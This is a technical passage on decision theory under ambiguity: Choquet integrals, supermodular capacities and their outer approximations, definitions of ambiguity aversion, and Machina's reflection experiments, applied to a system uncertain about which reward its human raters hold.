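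The converse also holds. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity*, prove that if the Choquet value equals the minimum over the core for every option, the capacity must be supermodular. They also show that a capacity is supermodular exactly when, for any two events with one inside the other, a single core distribution gives both events probabilities equal to their capacities. To see that this condition is sufficient, let P be a core distribution that matches ν on both A∩B and A∪B, for any events A and B. Then ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) = P(A) + P(B), which is at least ν(A) + ν(B).

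Supermodularity also makes the minimum easy to find. Each ordering of the states yields a core distribution by the procedure above, and Shapley proved that these are all the corner points of the core. The six orderings in the running example yield only two corners. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 orderings, but to value a policy the system needs only the one it gets by sorting the policy's payoffs. Montes, Miranda and Vicig point out in *2-Monotone Outer Approximations of Coherent Lower Probabilities* that no easy procedure of this kind exists for event bounds in general.

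### Two pools of raters

Suppose there is a fourth candidate reward, politeness (θ4), and the raters will come from one of two pools. In the first pool, half the raters reward brevity and half reward accuracy. In the second, half reward agreement and half reward politeness. The system has no information about which pool it will face, so its credal set consists of the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and every mixture of the two.

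Montes and colleagues use these two distributions, without the raters, to show how a credal set can fail to produce a supermodular capacity. Giving each event its lowest probability across the set produces a capacity called the lower envelope:

| Event | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Any single candidate | 0 |
| "θ1 or θ2", and "θ3 or θ4" | 0 |
| Any other pair | 0.5 |
| Any three candidates | 0.5 |
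| All four candidates | 1 |

Let A be "θ1 or θ3" and B be "θ2 or θ3". Each has weight 0.5. Their union, "θ1, θ2 or θ3", also has weight 0.5, and their overlap, θ3, has weight 0. Supermodularity would require the weights of the union and overlap to sum to at least 1, the sum of the weights of A and B, but they sum to only 0.5. The capacity fails Marinacci and Montrucchio's test because no single distribution matches the weights of both the union and the overlap. The union is least probable if the second pool is the right one, while θ3 is least probable if the first pool is.

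The failure changes what policies are worth. Consider a policy that pays 1, 1, 2 and 0 under the four candidates. It averages 1 with the first pool and 1 with the second, so its lower expectation is 1 and the system's ignorance about the pools does not affect it at all. Its Choquet value under the lower envelope is

0 + 1 × ν(θ1, θ2 or θ3) + 1 × ν(θ3) = 0.5.

A system using this value would give up the policy for a sure payoff of 0.6, although the policy averages 1 with either pool.

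The weights still determine the set of mixtures of the two pools. A distribution in their core must give at least 0.5 to "θ1 or θ3" and to "θ2 or θ4", so it gives each exactly 0.5. The same is true of "θ1 or θ4" and "θ2 or θ3". Therefore θ1 and θ2 are equally probable, and so are θ3 and θ4, which leaves only the mixtures of the two pools. The maxmin rule applied to this core gives the right answer of 1, so the information is lost in the Choquet formula, not in the weights.

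The policy is the sum of a bet of 1 on "θ1, θ2 or θ3" and a bet of 1 on θ3. The second event lies inside the first, so the bets are comonotonic and the Choquet integral adds their separate values, 0.5 and 0. But the first bet averages 1 with the first pool and 0.5 with the second, while the bet on θ3 averages 0 with the first pool and 0.5 with the second. Each bet does better with the pool where the other does worse, so they hedge each other across pools even though they never rank two candidates in opposite orders.

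A maxmin system values this hedge and so violates comonotonic independence. It ranks the bet on θ3 equal to a sure payoff of 0. When each is mixed half and half with the bet on "θ1, θ2 or θ3", the mixture containing the bet on θ3 is worth 0.5 and the mixture containing the sure 0 is worth 0.25. All the options are comonotonic, so a Choquet agent would have to be indifferent between the two mixtures. Schmeidler restricted independence to comonotonic options because he took them to offer no hedge. This assumption holds when the system is ignorant about the candidates one by one, but it fails when the system is choosing between whole hypotheses about the population of raters.

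This kind of failure needs at least four candidates. Marinacci and Montrucchio note that with three or fewer, every lower envelope is supermodular. With three candidates, any two different pairs together cover all three, so every distribution gives their union probability 1. A distribution that matches the capacity on the pairs' overlap therefore matches it on their union too.

### A comparison that the weights cannot hold

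Another problem can arise with only three candidates. Suppose the system knows only that raters who reward accuracy (θ2) are at least as common as raters who reward agreement (θ3). A policy pays 1 under brevity (θ1), 2 under accuracy and 0 under agreement. Its mean payoff is P(θ1) + 2P(θ2), which equals 1 + P(θ2) − P(θ3) because the three probabilities add up to 1. The mean payoff is therefore at least 1, since P(θ2) ≥ P(θ3).

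de Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda give the example in abstract form in *n-Monotone lower previsions*. Apart from the event that contains all three candidates, only "θ1 or θ2" has a lowest probability above zero. Its lowest probability is 0.5, since agreement cannot account for more than half the raters. This lower envelope is supermodular, as it has to be with three states. Yet the Choquet value of the policy is 0 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.5.

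This time the weights have lost information. Their core contains every distribution in which agreement has a probability of at most one half, including one in which half the raters reward brevity, half reward agreement and none reward accuracy. That distribution contradicts what the system knows. Gilboa and Schmeidler warned of both problems. The lower envelope of a credal set need not be supermodular, and even when it is, the core may contain distributions outside the credal set.

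A supermodular capacity's inability to express comparisons is a serious limitation for candidate rewards, because a developer may have good reason to think that more raters care about one thing than about another without being able to put a useful lower bound on the size of either group.

Both errors are on the side of caution. The first step of the proof holds for any capacity, so the Choquet value is never above the minimum over the core. That minimum is never above the minimum over the original credal set, because the core always contains that set. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) states as a lemma that the Choquet integral of a lower envelope never exceeds the worst-case expectation over the credal set, and equals it when the envelope is supermodular. The equality concerns the full core, so the comparison example is consistent with it. A Choquet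 system will not overstate what a policy guarantees, but it understates what some policies guarantee and not others. As the sure 0.6 shows, this can make it choose a policy that is worse with either pool.

### The nearest supermodular capacity

A designer may still want a supermodular capacity, because its Choquet integral is easy to calculate and agrees with the maxmin rule applied to its core. Montes and colleagues look for a supermodular capacity Q that gives each event at most its original weight. The core of Q then contains the whole original credal set, so Q adds no information and is called an outer approximation. To keep Q as close as possible to the original weights, they minimise the total reduction in weight over all events.

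The calculation is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are masses m(B), one for each event B, and Q(A) is the sum of the masses of all the events inside A. The mass of an event is therefore whatever weight it has beyond the masses of the smaller events within it, and it can be negative. The constraints are:

- The masses add up to 1, and the empty event has none.
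- No single candidate has a negative mass.
- For every event and every two candidates in it, the masses of the sub-events that contain both candidates add up to at least 0. With the previous condition, this makes Q supermodular.
- No event receives more than its original weight.

In the two-pool example, supermodularity limits the combined weight of "θ1 or θ3" and "θ2 or θ3" to 0.5, because "θ1, θ2 or θ3" has weight 0.5 and θ3 has weight 0. Their original weights add up to 1, so they must fall by at least 0.5 in total. The same argument with θ4 in place of θ3 shows that the weights of "θ1 or θ4" and "θ2 or θ4" must also fall by at least 0.5 in total. The total reduction is therefore at least 1. Montes and colleagues' first approximation achieves this minimum by lowering the weights of all four pairs to 0.25 and changing nothing else.

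Their second approximation does equally well. It gives 0.3 each to "θ1 or θ3" and "θ2 or θ4", and 0.2 each to the other two pairs. Any other weighting that gives x to each of the first two pairs and 0.5 − x to each of the others, with x between 0 and 0.5, does just as well.

These ties affect decisions. A policy that yields 1 under brevity and agreement, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.5 with either pool. It is worth 0.25 under the first approximation and 0.3 under the second, and other equally close approximations put it anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Offered a sure 0.4 instead, a maxmin system would keep the policy, while a system with the first approximation would take the 0.4. Nothing about the raters determines which approximation to use. Minimising the sum of squared reductions gives a unique answer, here the first approximation, but Montes and colleagues find the squared distance harder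 to interpret. *Approximation of Coherent Lower Probabilities by 2-Monotone Measures* (Bronevich and Augustin, 2009) had already characterised the whole set of optimal approximations and provided iterative algorithms for calculating them.

The loss is also easy to overlook. Montes and colleagues prove that if no other supermodular outer approximation improves on Q, then Q keeps the original lowest and highest probabilities of each individual candidate. Only the bounds for groups of candidates become looser. For example, the core of the first approximation includes a distribution that no mixture of the two pools produces, (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5), in which half the raters reward politeness and none reward brevity.

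The opposite approach is to shrink the credal set until its lower envelope becomes supermodular. Montes and colleagues object that this adds unwarranted information, and the two-pool example supports their objection. Every mixture of the pools has the form (a, a, 0.5 − a, 0.5 − a). If a could range from a₁ to a₂, the supermodular inequality for "θ1 or θ3" and "θ2 or θ3" would require 1 − (a₂ − a₁) to be at least 1, so a₁ and a₂ would have to be equal. The designer would therefore have to assign each pool an exact probability, which the evidence does not provide.

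The problem also grows quickly with the number of candidates. A capacity over n candidates has 2ⁿ − 2 free numbers, which is 1,022 for ten candidates. The linear programme has 2ⁿ + n + 2ⁿ⁻² × n(n − 1)/2 constraints. That is 44 for four candidates and 12,554 for ten, which is manageable, but about 51 million for twenty.

### What the cheaper families give up

Several families of supermodular capacities need fewer numbers or have more structure. The simplest uses probability intervals, which give each candidate a lowest and a highest probability, 2n numbers in all. The weight of an event is either the sum of the lowest probabilities inside it or 1 minus the sum of the highest probabilities outside it, whichever is larger. The cautious capacity in the running example belongs to this family. It gives the brevity candidate a probability of exactly 1/3 and each of the others a range from 0 to 2/3.

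Probability intervals for single candidates cannot express knowledge about a group of candidates unless it follows from those intervals. In the two-pool example, each candidate has a probability between 0 and 0.5, and these bounds give every pair a weight of 0. The policy that earns reward under brevity and agreement then has a value of 0, whereas a maxmin system values it at 0.5.

A contamination model needs only n numbers. The designer starts with a best guess P₀ and a number ε between 0 and 1 that measures distrust of it. Every event A short of certainty gets the weight (1 − ε)P₀(A). A policy's value is then (1 − ε) times its mean under P₀, plus ε times its worst payoff. The model applies the same distrust to everything, so it cannot combine firm knowledge that a third of the raters reward brevity with complete ignorance about how the rest divide. Its best approximation to the running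 example sets ε at 2/3 and puts all of P₀ on brevity, which lowers the value of g from 3.67 to 3, its worst payoff. For the two pools, no contamination model is an outer approximation, because each candidate on its own has a lowest probability of 0 and P₀ would have to be 0 everywhere. The pari mutuel model, which also distorts a single probability and comes from horse-race betting, does provide an outer approximation, but it gives every pair a weight of 0, as intervals do.

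A belief function is a capacity whose masses are all non-negative, so each mass can represent evidence that supports a set of candidates without favouring any member of it. Feedback that rules out some candidates and leaves the rest undecided produces masses of this kind. The cautious capacity, for example, has a mass of 1/3 on θ1 and 2/3 on the set containing θ2 and θ3. The Choquet value is also easy to interpret, as the average of the policy's worst payoffs in each set, weighted by the masses. For g this is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 4, or 3.67.

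Every belief function is supermodular, but some supermodular capacities are not belief functions. Another example from Montes and colleagues shows the difference. It has four interchangeable candidates, and the lower envelope gives 0.1 to each single candidate, 0.4 to each pair and 0.6 to each group of three. Supermodularity limits two overlapping pairs to a combined weight of 0.6 + 0.1, so the closest supermodular capacity gives each pair 0.35. The mass of each pair is then 0.15, and a group of three has a mass of 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.15 = −0.15, which a belief function does not allow. A closest belief function lowers the pairs to 0.3. The other families lose more:

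| Family | One candidate | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lower envelope | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Supermodular capacity | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Belief function | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability intervals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pari mutuel | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A belief function can have as many masses as there are events, but a system needs to store only the positive ones, which may be few when there are few pieces of evidence. In *Outer Approximating Coherent Lower Probabilities with Belief Functions*, Montes, Miranda and Vicig show that the problem of finding a good belief function for a given credal set may have infinitely many solutions, and that an average of two solutions need not be a solution. They also study two narrower families, necessity measures and probability boxes, which have a finite number of optimal approximations. Necessity measures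 require the sets with positive mass to be nested, which excludes the running example because θ1 lies outside the set containing θ2 and θ3. Probability boxes bound a cumulative distribution, so in their basic form they need the candidates to be ordered, and brevity, accuracy and agreement have no obvious order.

For some kinds of evidence, storing the distributions themselves takes fewer numbers than storing event weights. Two pools over ten candidates take 18 numbers, and the maxmin value of a policy is the lower of two averages. Chau and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers typically construct lower probabilities from a set of predictors. In that case the list of distributions already exists, and converting it into event weights may lose information but cannot add any. When the evidence consists of bounds on single candidates, storing the bounds takes fewer numbers. If each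 of ten candidates has a probability between 0 and 0.2, the interval model needs 20 numbers, while the credal set has 252 corners, one for each way of choosing five candidates to receive 0.2.

A Choquet system can handle the two pools correctly if the designer treats the pools as the states and a policy's payoff in each as its average over that pool's raters. A capacity that gives each pool 0 and the two together 1 is supermodular, and its Choquet integral is the lower of the two averages. The policy with payoffs 1, 1, 2 and 0 is then worth 1 again. The same method works for any finite list of distributions, but the capacity is then defined over hypotheses about the population of raters instead of over candidate rewards.

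## Does the capacity record beliefs or tastes?

The milder capacity in the running example gives accuracy raters (θ2) a weight of 1/6, although an even split of the undecided raters would give them 1/3. The missing 1/6 could reflect how little the system knows about the raters, or how much it dislikes not knowing. Schmeidler's theorem links a supermodular capacity to a preference for mixtures, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Some small examples make it hard to equate supermodularity with ambiguity aversion, as many economists have done since the theorem.

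### Two capacities for Ellsberg's urn

In *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (1999), Epstein assigns two different capacities to the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow:

| Event | First capacity | Second capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| Black | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Yellow | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Black or yellow | 13/24 | 8/24 |
| Red or black | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Red or yellow | 12/24 | 12/24 |

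An agent with the first capacity makes the typical Ellsberg choices. It prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or black". But the capacity is not supermodular, because the separate values of black and yellow add up to 14/24, while the value of "black or yellow" is only 13/24. The second capacity is supermodular, but an agent that uses it makes the opposite choices and so appears to like ambiguity.

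The second example works only because the agent gives red a weight of 1/12 despite knowing that a third of the balls are red. Epstein accepts that supermodularity implies aversion if all distributions in the core agree on the probability of each known event. Here that means a weight of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Let black and yellow each have weight c. The supermodular inequality for red and black then requires "red or black" to weigh at least 1/3 + c, and the inequality for "red or black" and "black or yellow" requires it to weigh at most 1/3 + c. Its weight is therefore exactly 1/3 + c, which is at most 2/3 because c cannot exceed 1/3, so the agent never prefers the unknown odds.

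The first example still works after the same correction. The known events keep their values of 1/3 and 2/3, black and yellow get 0.3 each, and "red or black" and "red or yellow" get 0.5 each. The agent still makes Ellsberg's choices, and its capacity still isn't supermodular. It values a bet on red at 1/3 and a bet on black at 0.3, but an even mixture of the two at only 0.25, so an agent can dislike unknown odds without liking hedges.

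Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, similarly show that an agent can always like hedging without choosing as Ellsberg's subjects did. Their agent judges ambiguous options by the worst distribution in a set and also distorts known probabilities pessimistically. Its choices can differ from those of Ellsberg's subjects if it distorts known odds more than unknown ones. Schmeidler's setting excludes this case by assuming expected utility for known lotteries. A designer can build that assumption into a system, but it may not hold for people.

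Epstein takes a third example from Zhang. An urn holds 100 balls, each red, blue, green or white. Red and blue together make up 50 of them, and so do green and blue, so red and green are equally common, as are blue and white. Four pairs of colours have a known probability of one half, but no single colour has a known probability. Zhang suggests giving each event the probability of the most likely event inside it whose probability is known. The result is the capacity from the two-pool example in the previous section, which is not supermodular. Red and green replace the first pool's candidates, and blue and white replace the second's.

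Epstein shows that Zhang's rule doesn't always amount to uncertainty aversion, even though it looks very cautious. In a counterexample from Marinacci, three overlapping events together cover every possibility, and each has a stated probability of 1/6. No probability distribution fits those figures, because the union must have a probability of 1, which can't exceed the sum of the three probabilities, 1/2. A developer who combined inconsistent surveys of raters could end up with figures like these.

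### Defining aversion by comparison

Epstein's own definition follows the theory of risk aversion. In that theory, we first define when one agent is more averse than another, then choose a neutral benchmark, and call an agent averse if it is more averse than some neutral agent. Epstein's neutral agent assigns a probability to every event and judges an option only by the probabilities of its outcomes, though not necessarily by expected utility. The modeller also has to specify in advance which events are unambiguous.

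For bets, the definition requires a probability distribution P such that whenever an unambiguous event is at least as probable under P as some other event, the agent is at least as willing to bet on it, and strictly more willing if it is strictly more probable. With Ellsberg's urn, the even distribution meets this requirement for the typical choices, but no distribution meets it for the opposite choices. An agent that makes the opposite choices prefers betting on "red or black" to betting on "black or yellow", so P must make red more probable than yellow. Since red is unambiguous, the agent would then have to prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, which it does not.

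This test depends only on the order of the weights. Taking the square root of every weight preserves that order but can destroy supermodularity, so Epstein concludes that the two properties have little to do with each other.

Ghirardato and Marinacci proposed another definition in *Ambiguity Made Precise* (2002), with expected utility as the neutral benchmark. An agent is ambiguity averse if some expected utility agent with the same utility function values every option at least as highly as the agent does. A Choquet agent meets this definition exactly when its capacity ν has a nonempty core. If P is the benchmark agent's distribution, comparing how the two agents value a bet on any event A shows that P(A) ≥ ν(A), so P is in the core. Conversely, if P is in the core, the Choquet value of an option never exceeds its expectation under P, as the previous section showed.

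Every supermodular capacity has a non-empty core, but so do Zhang's capacity and Epstein's first, since both cores contain the even distribution. Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition doesn't require a list of unambiguous events, but under it an agent that only underweights known odds counts as averse to ambiguity.

A designer who wants the system to value hedges needs a supermodular capacity. A non-empty core is enough if the designer only wants some single probability to justify valuing every policy at least as highly as the system does.

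### One capacity, several states of belief

None of these definitions separates ignorance from dislike of it. The α-maxmin rule shows how thoroughly a capacity can confuse them. It values an option at

V(f) = α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff),

where the two extremes come from a credal set and α measures pessimism. With α = 1 this is the maxmin rule. Let p again be the share of raters who reward accuracy, and consider three systems:

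| Range of p the system allows | α | Weight of θ2 | Value of the blunt policy f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| 1/12 to 7/12 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 2.5 |

The first system is completely ignorant of the split and dislikes this only moderately. The last considers a fairly narrow range and always assumes the worst within it. They agree about every possible policy, so no series of choices between policies could distinguish them. This is because a policy's mean payoff is linear in p, and the first system's lower α exactly offsets its wider range.

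New evidence could distinguish the first system from the last. Suppose a survey shows that p is between 1/6 and 1/2. The first system raises its value for f from 2.5 to 3.25, since it still gives a quarter of the weight to the best case. The last system learns nothing new and stays at 2.5. A developer who finds a system too timid needs to know which kind it is, because more labels would help only the first.

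Under α-maxmin, a system can also fail to prefer hedges. Suppose it knows nothing about three candidates, so that any distribution is possible, and α is 3/4. A bet of 1 on θ1 is worth 0.25, and so is one on θ2, but an even mixture of the two bets pays at most 1/2 and is worth only 0.125. With five candidates, each candidate has a weight of 0.25, and the weights add up to more than 1, so the core is empty and the system is not averse even by Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition.

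The weight an agent gives to an option's best payoff also need not measure its optimism. Hartmann and Baccelli (2025), in *Obvious representations*, study agents who value each option at a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, with a weight that may differ between options. All the standard models take this form. Under the cautious capacity, f is worth 1 and its payoffs range from 0 to 9, so its best payoff has a weight of 1/9. The neutral policy g is worth 3.67 and its payoffs range from 3 to 4, so its best payoff has a weight of 2/3. The weight differs even though the system did not become more hopeful or learn anything between the two evaluations. Hartmann and Baccelli warn against reading such weights as beliefs.

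### What it costs to separate them

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the smooth model in 2005. It puts a probability μ on each distribution P that might be correct, and values an option at

V(f) = the average, weighted by μ, of φ(expected utility of f under P).

In this model, μ represents the agent's beliefs and the shape of φ represents its attitude to ambiguity. Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, notes that the agent is ambiguity averse, in a natural sense for this model, exactly when φ is concave.

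Suppose φ is the square root and μ gives equal probability to p = 0 and p = 2/3. Policy f then has a mean payoff of 1 or 7. The average of √1 and √7 is about 1.82, which corresponds to a sure payoff of 3.32, so the system prefers g, which is worth 3.67. If μ is instead spread evenly over all values of p from 0 to 2/3, with the same φ, f is worth a sure 3.79 and the system prefers f.

The square root applies to the mean over raters, so it has no effect once the split is known. If a survey finds an even split, f is worth 4. The curved utility function discussed earlier, by contrast, made a system cautious even about known odds. But the separation depends on μ, and the designer has no more evidence for μ than for p. The designer still lacks a probability, now one over distributions, and the choice between two equally arbitrary versions of it decides between f and g. To elicit μ from an agent,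 an observer would also need bets on which distribution is correct, such as bets on how the pool divides.

In *Calibrated Uncertainty*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2019) do not use μ. They consider a group of agents who share the same information but differ in their attitudes. If every agent would rather bet on A than on B, A counts as more likely. If the agents disagree, the events are unranked. Under their axioms, a belief function π represents this shared judgement and gives each event A a range of probabilities from π(A) to 1 − π(not A). One event counts as more likely than another when both ends of its range are at least as high. A separate function represents each agent's attitude by converting a range into a single equivalent probability.

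In the running example, the cautious capacity could serve as π. The range for θ1 is the single value 1/3, while the range for θ2 runs from 0 to 2/3, so the group cannot rank bets on the two. A strongly ambiguity-averse member prefers to bet on θ1, and one who likes ambiguity prefers θ2. A moderately averse member might treat the range for θ2 as equivalent to a known chance of 1/6, which gives the milder capacity. Here π represents the evidence, and each member's caution enters through how they evaluate the range.

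Separating beliefs from tastes in this way requires a population of agents with identical information and a full range of attitudes, whereas Savage needed only one agent. Gul and Pesendorfer also rely on a rich supply of events. They point out that with a finite number of states, betting behaviour does not determine a unique belief function. A list of candidate rewards may well be finite. A designer who builds the beliefs and the attitude separately does not have to elicit them, but still has to choose the attitude.

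In *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), Van Oosten and Wang separate risk from ambiguity by replacing each weight with g(ν(E)), where ν agrees with the known probabilities and g distorts probabilities of every kind. The value of ν(E) is the known chance that the agent finds as attractive as a bet on E. Suppose an agent gives a bet on θ2 a weight of 0.25 and would exchange it for a known chance of 0.3. Then ν(θ2) is 0.3, and g lowers it to 0.25. An observer who did not ask about known chances might have attributed the whole drop from 1/3 to 0.25 to ambiguity.

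*Aggregate then evaluate* (2025), by the same authors, extends the idea to any way of evaluating gambles with known odds. The agent first assigns each option a single distribution of outcomes and only then evaluates it. In the paper's version of Ellsberg's urn, three bets pay $6 on blue, $5 on yellow and $4 on red, and a fourth option pays a sure $1. Suppose two agents both assign chances of 0.25 to blue and 0.28 to yellow, which add up to less than the 2/3 the colours share. The agent that maximises the mean payoff ranks blue first, then yellow, red and the sure dollar, while the one that averages the square roots of the prizes has the reverse ranking, solely because their attitudes to risk differ.

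Both proposals need events with known probabilities, which a random number generator can provide for a machine. However, Van Oosten and Wang acknowledge that ν still mixes belief with ambiguity attitude. A value of 0.3 for θ2 could come from complete ignorance of the split with α at 0.55, or from pure pessimism over a range from 0.3 to about 0.37.

### Machina's reflection example

Each of Ellsberg's bets has only two outcomes. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) explain that when a bet has three, an agent may mind ambiguity about the two lower outcomes more than ambiguity about the two higher ones. Mark Machina used three-outcome bets in 2009 to test the Choquet model. In one version of his reflection example, an urn has 20 balls. Ten are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and the other ten are black or green in unknown proportion.

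| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| B | $0 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| C | $25 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| D | $25 | $25 | $50 | $0 |

Reading the row for A backwards gives D, and reading B backwards gives C. The agent's information is the same in both directions, so if it prefers A to B, it has good reason to prefer D to C.

A Choquet agent that prefers bet A to bet B must also prefer C to D, whatever its capacity, a property Machina called tail-separability. Bets A and B both pay at least $25 unless the ball is red. They differ only in the last step of the Choquet formula, from $25 to $50, where the weight is that of yellow for A and black for B. Bets C and D both pay at least $25 unless the ball is green, and they differ in the same last step.

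*Betting on Machina's reflection example* (L'Haridon and Placido, 2010) found that over 70 per cent of subjects violated it. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (Aerts, Haven and Sozzo, 2016) gives the counts for the 94 students. *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making* (Aerts, Geriente and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with 200 colleagues and friends. Both experiments included a second version, in which the bets share their best prize instead of their worst.

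| Experiment | A and D | B and C | A and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Haridon and Placido, shared worst prize | 44 | 24 | 11 | 15 |
| L'Haridon and Placido, shared best prize | 47 | 33 | 8 | 6 |
| Aerts, Geriente and colleagues, shared worst prize | 64 | 59 | 51 | 26 |
| Aerts, Geriente and colleagues, shared best prize | 80 | 50 | 54 | 16 |

The choices in the first two columns violate tail-separability. Among the students, 68 of 94 (72 per cent) made such choices in the first version and 80 of 94 (85 per cent) in the second. In the later experiment, the counts were 123 and 130 of 200, respectively.

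Aerts, Geriente and colleagues read their results as failing to confirm the earlier pattern, because on average people preferred A to B but showed no significant preference between C and D. The individual choices look less favourable to the Choquet model. By symmetry, a Choquet agent should be indifferent within each pair. If all subjects had been indifferent and chosen at random, about half would have violated the property, but well over half did each time. A habit of alternating between the options could also produce this excess, and forced choices cannot rule that out.

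The same experimenters tested Machina's other example, in which an urn has 50 balls that are red or yellow and 51 that are black or green. The first pair of bets offers a choice between known odds and slightly better but ambiguous odds. In the second pair, both bets are ambiguous, and the 51st ball gives one a slight edge. Machina predicted that people would choose the known odds in the first pair and the bet with the edge in the second, a combination the Choquet model again rules out. Of the 200 people, 59 chose this combination, 17 chose the opposite one, and the other 124 made choices the model allows. The averages therefore fit Machina's prediction better than most individuals' choices do.

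Other models also fail the reflection example. Suppose $25 is worth half as much as $50, and let y and b be the probabilities of yellow and black. The mean payoff is 12.5 + 50y for A and 12.5 + 50b for D. For both B and C it is 12.5 + 25y + 25b, which is the average of the means for A and D, whatever the values of y and b. A maxmin agent therefore values B and C equally, and at least as highly as the average of its values for A and D. If it preferred A to B and D to C, its values for A and D would add up to more than twice its value for B, which is impossible. The smooth model with a concave φ fails by the same argument, and a different utility for $25 changes only the weights in the average. Siniscalchi reports the same result for variational preferences, a generalisation of maxmin that penalises implausible distributions.

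The argument does not rule out choosing B and C, which a maxmin agent may do if it thinks the two halves of the urn are unlikely to be unfavourable together. So all 68 of the students' reversals in the first version count against the Choquet model, but only the 44 in which they chose A and D count against maxmin.

Those 44 may still be averse to ambiguity. Bet A exposes a person to one unknown proportion, and bet B to two, each with smaller stakes. Siniscalchi constructs an agent that takes a bet's expected utility under an even distribution and subtracts a penalty for each source of ambiguity. The penalty grows more slowly as the stakes rise, so one large exposure is penalized less than two small ones. With utilities of 0, 2 and 4 for the three prizes and one of his penalty functions, A and D are worth about 1.79, and B and C about 1.78. This agent is ambiguity averse by Ghirardato and Marinacci's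 definition but not by Schmeidler's. Choosing A and D is evidence against a general liking for hedges, which is the part of ambiguity aversion that supermodularity captures.

Joffily and van de Laar (2025), in *A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox*, attribute the aversion in both Ellsberg's and Machina's examples to pessimistic prior beliefs about outcomes that people have not observed. On this account, the aversion reflects beliefs rather than tastes, and the choices alone do not refute that explanation.

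### Tossing the coin first

Schmeidler's definition also assumes that a mixture of two options is a hedge. In his reply to Raiffa, Saito questioned this assumption for a coin tossed before the state is settled. Under the cautious capacity, a toss between f and the flattering policy h is worth 4 if the system averages the payoffs within each state and 1 if it averages the values of the two policies.

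The argument for 4 is that the coin does not influence the raters. An opponent who knew the system's rule and could choose how the pool is divided, but could not see the coin, could not push the mean below 4. Only an opponent who saw the coin first could hold it to 1.

The case for 1 is that the system ends up with a single policy, so it gains nothing by judging a plan by how it will value the result.

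Under the maxmin rule, the disagreement is about which distributions belong in the credal set. If every distribution in the set treats the coin and the pool as independent, the toss is worth 4. For the toss to be worth 1, the set must also include distributions in which no raters reward accuracy if the coin selects f, and two thirds of the pool do if it selects h. These distributions are absurd as beliefs about the pool, and make sense only as a way to represent an agent that evaluates the worst case afresh after the toss. The toss is therefore a hedge for a designer who judges the whole procedure in advance and can make the system keep to it, but not for a system that evaluates its options again once the coin has landed.

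Dean and Ortoleva define hedging in a way that avoids much of this dispute. They mix the outcomes within each state to reach a utility halfway between those of the original outcomes, whereas Schmeidler mixes the probabilities of receiving them. In the running example, the hedge would be a single policy that scores 3 under brevity and 4.5 under both accuracy and agreement. It is worth 4 before and after any toss, but the designer has to find a policy that earns those scores.

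## Where does a trained system's uncertainty about its reward come from?

The running example stipulates that the training data contain no comparisons between an accurate answer and an agreeable one. A real system's reward may be uncertain for at least four reasons: raters make mistakes, raters disagree, the data may fit several rewards equally well, and the written rules used in training may be vague or contradictory. Some of these leave a developer with ordinary risk, while others leave ambiguity that a capacity might represent.

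### Mistakes and disagreements

Mistaken labels are the easiest problem to handle. Suppose raters pick one answer over another in 62 of 100 comparisons. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52 to 72 per cent, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a difference in reward of between 0.1 and 0.9. If the rate is still 62 per cent after 10,000 comparisons, the interval for the difference narrows to 0.45 to 0.53.

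Mistakes in raters' choices can even help the developer learn the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that raters who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the options. For example, they would make the same choices whether three answers had rewards of 9, 4 and 0 or 5, 4 and 0. Yet a policy that gives the best or the worst answer with equal probability averages 4.5 under the first set of rewards and 2.5 under the second, so the developer cannot tell whether it beats always giving the middle answer. Raters who make more mistakes when two answers are close in reward also reveal how far apart the answers are. This works only if the developer knows how the error rate depends on the difference in reward, and Xing's example of inattentive raters showed how much goes wrong otherwise.

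Some raters are also more reliable than others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the difference in reward between two answers by a factor that depends on the rater's background. They estimate the reward and the factor together and derive confidence intervals for the reward. A rater with a negative factor tends to pick the worse answer, and they call such a rater "non-expert or even adversarial". But a competent rater who values something else would make the same picks, so assuming one shared reward can make a difference in values look like unreliability.

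Such differences are likely in a large pool. One dataset that Liu, Lu and Sun describe has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. If developers record who made each judgement and each person judges enough pairs, they can estimate how many people hold each view. The remaining uncertainty is then mostly risk, as with brevity (θ1), which a known third of raters reward in the running example. Disagreement produces ambiguity when the data do not show how many raters hold each view, as with accuracy (θ2) and agreement (θ3).

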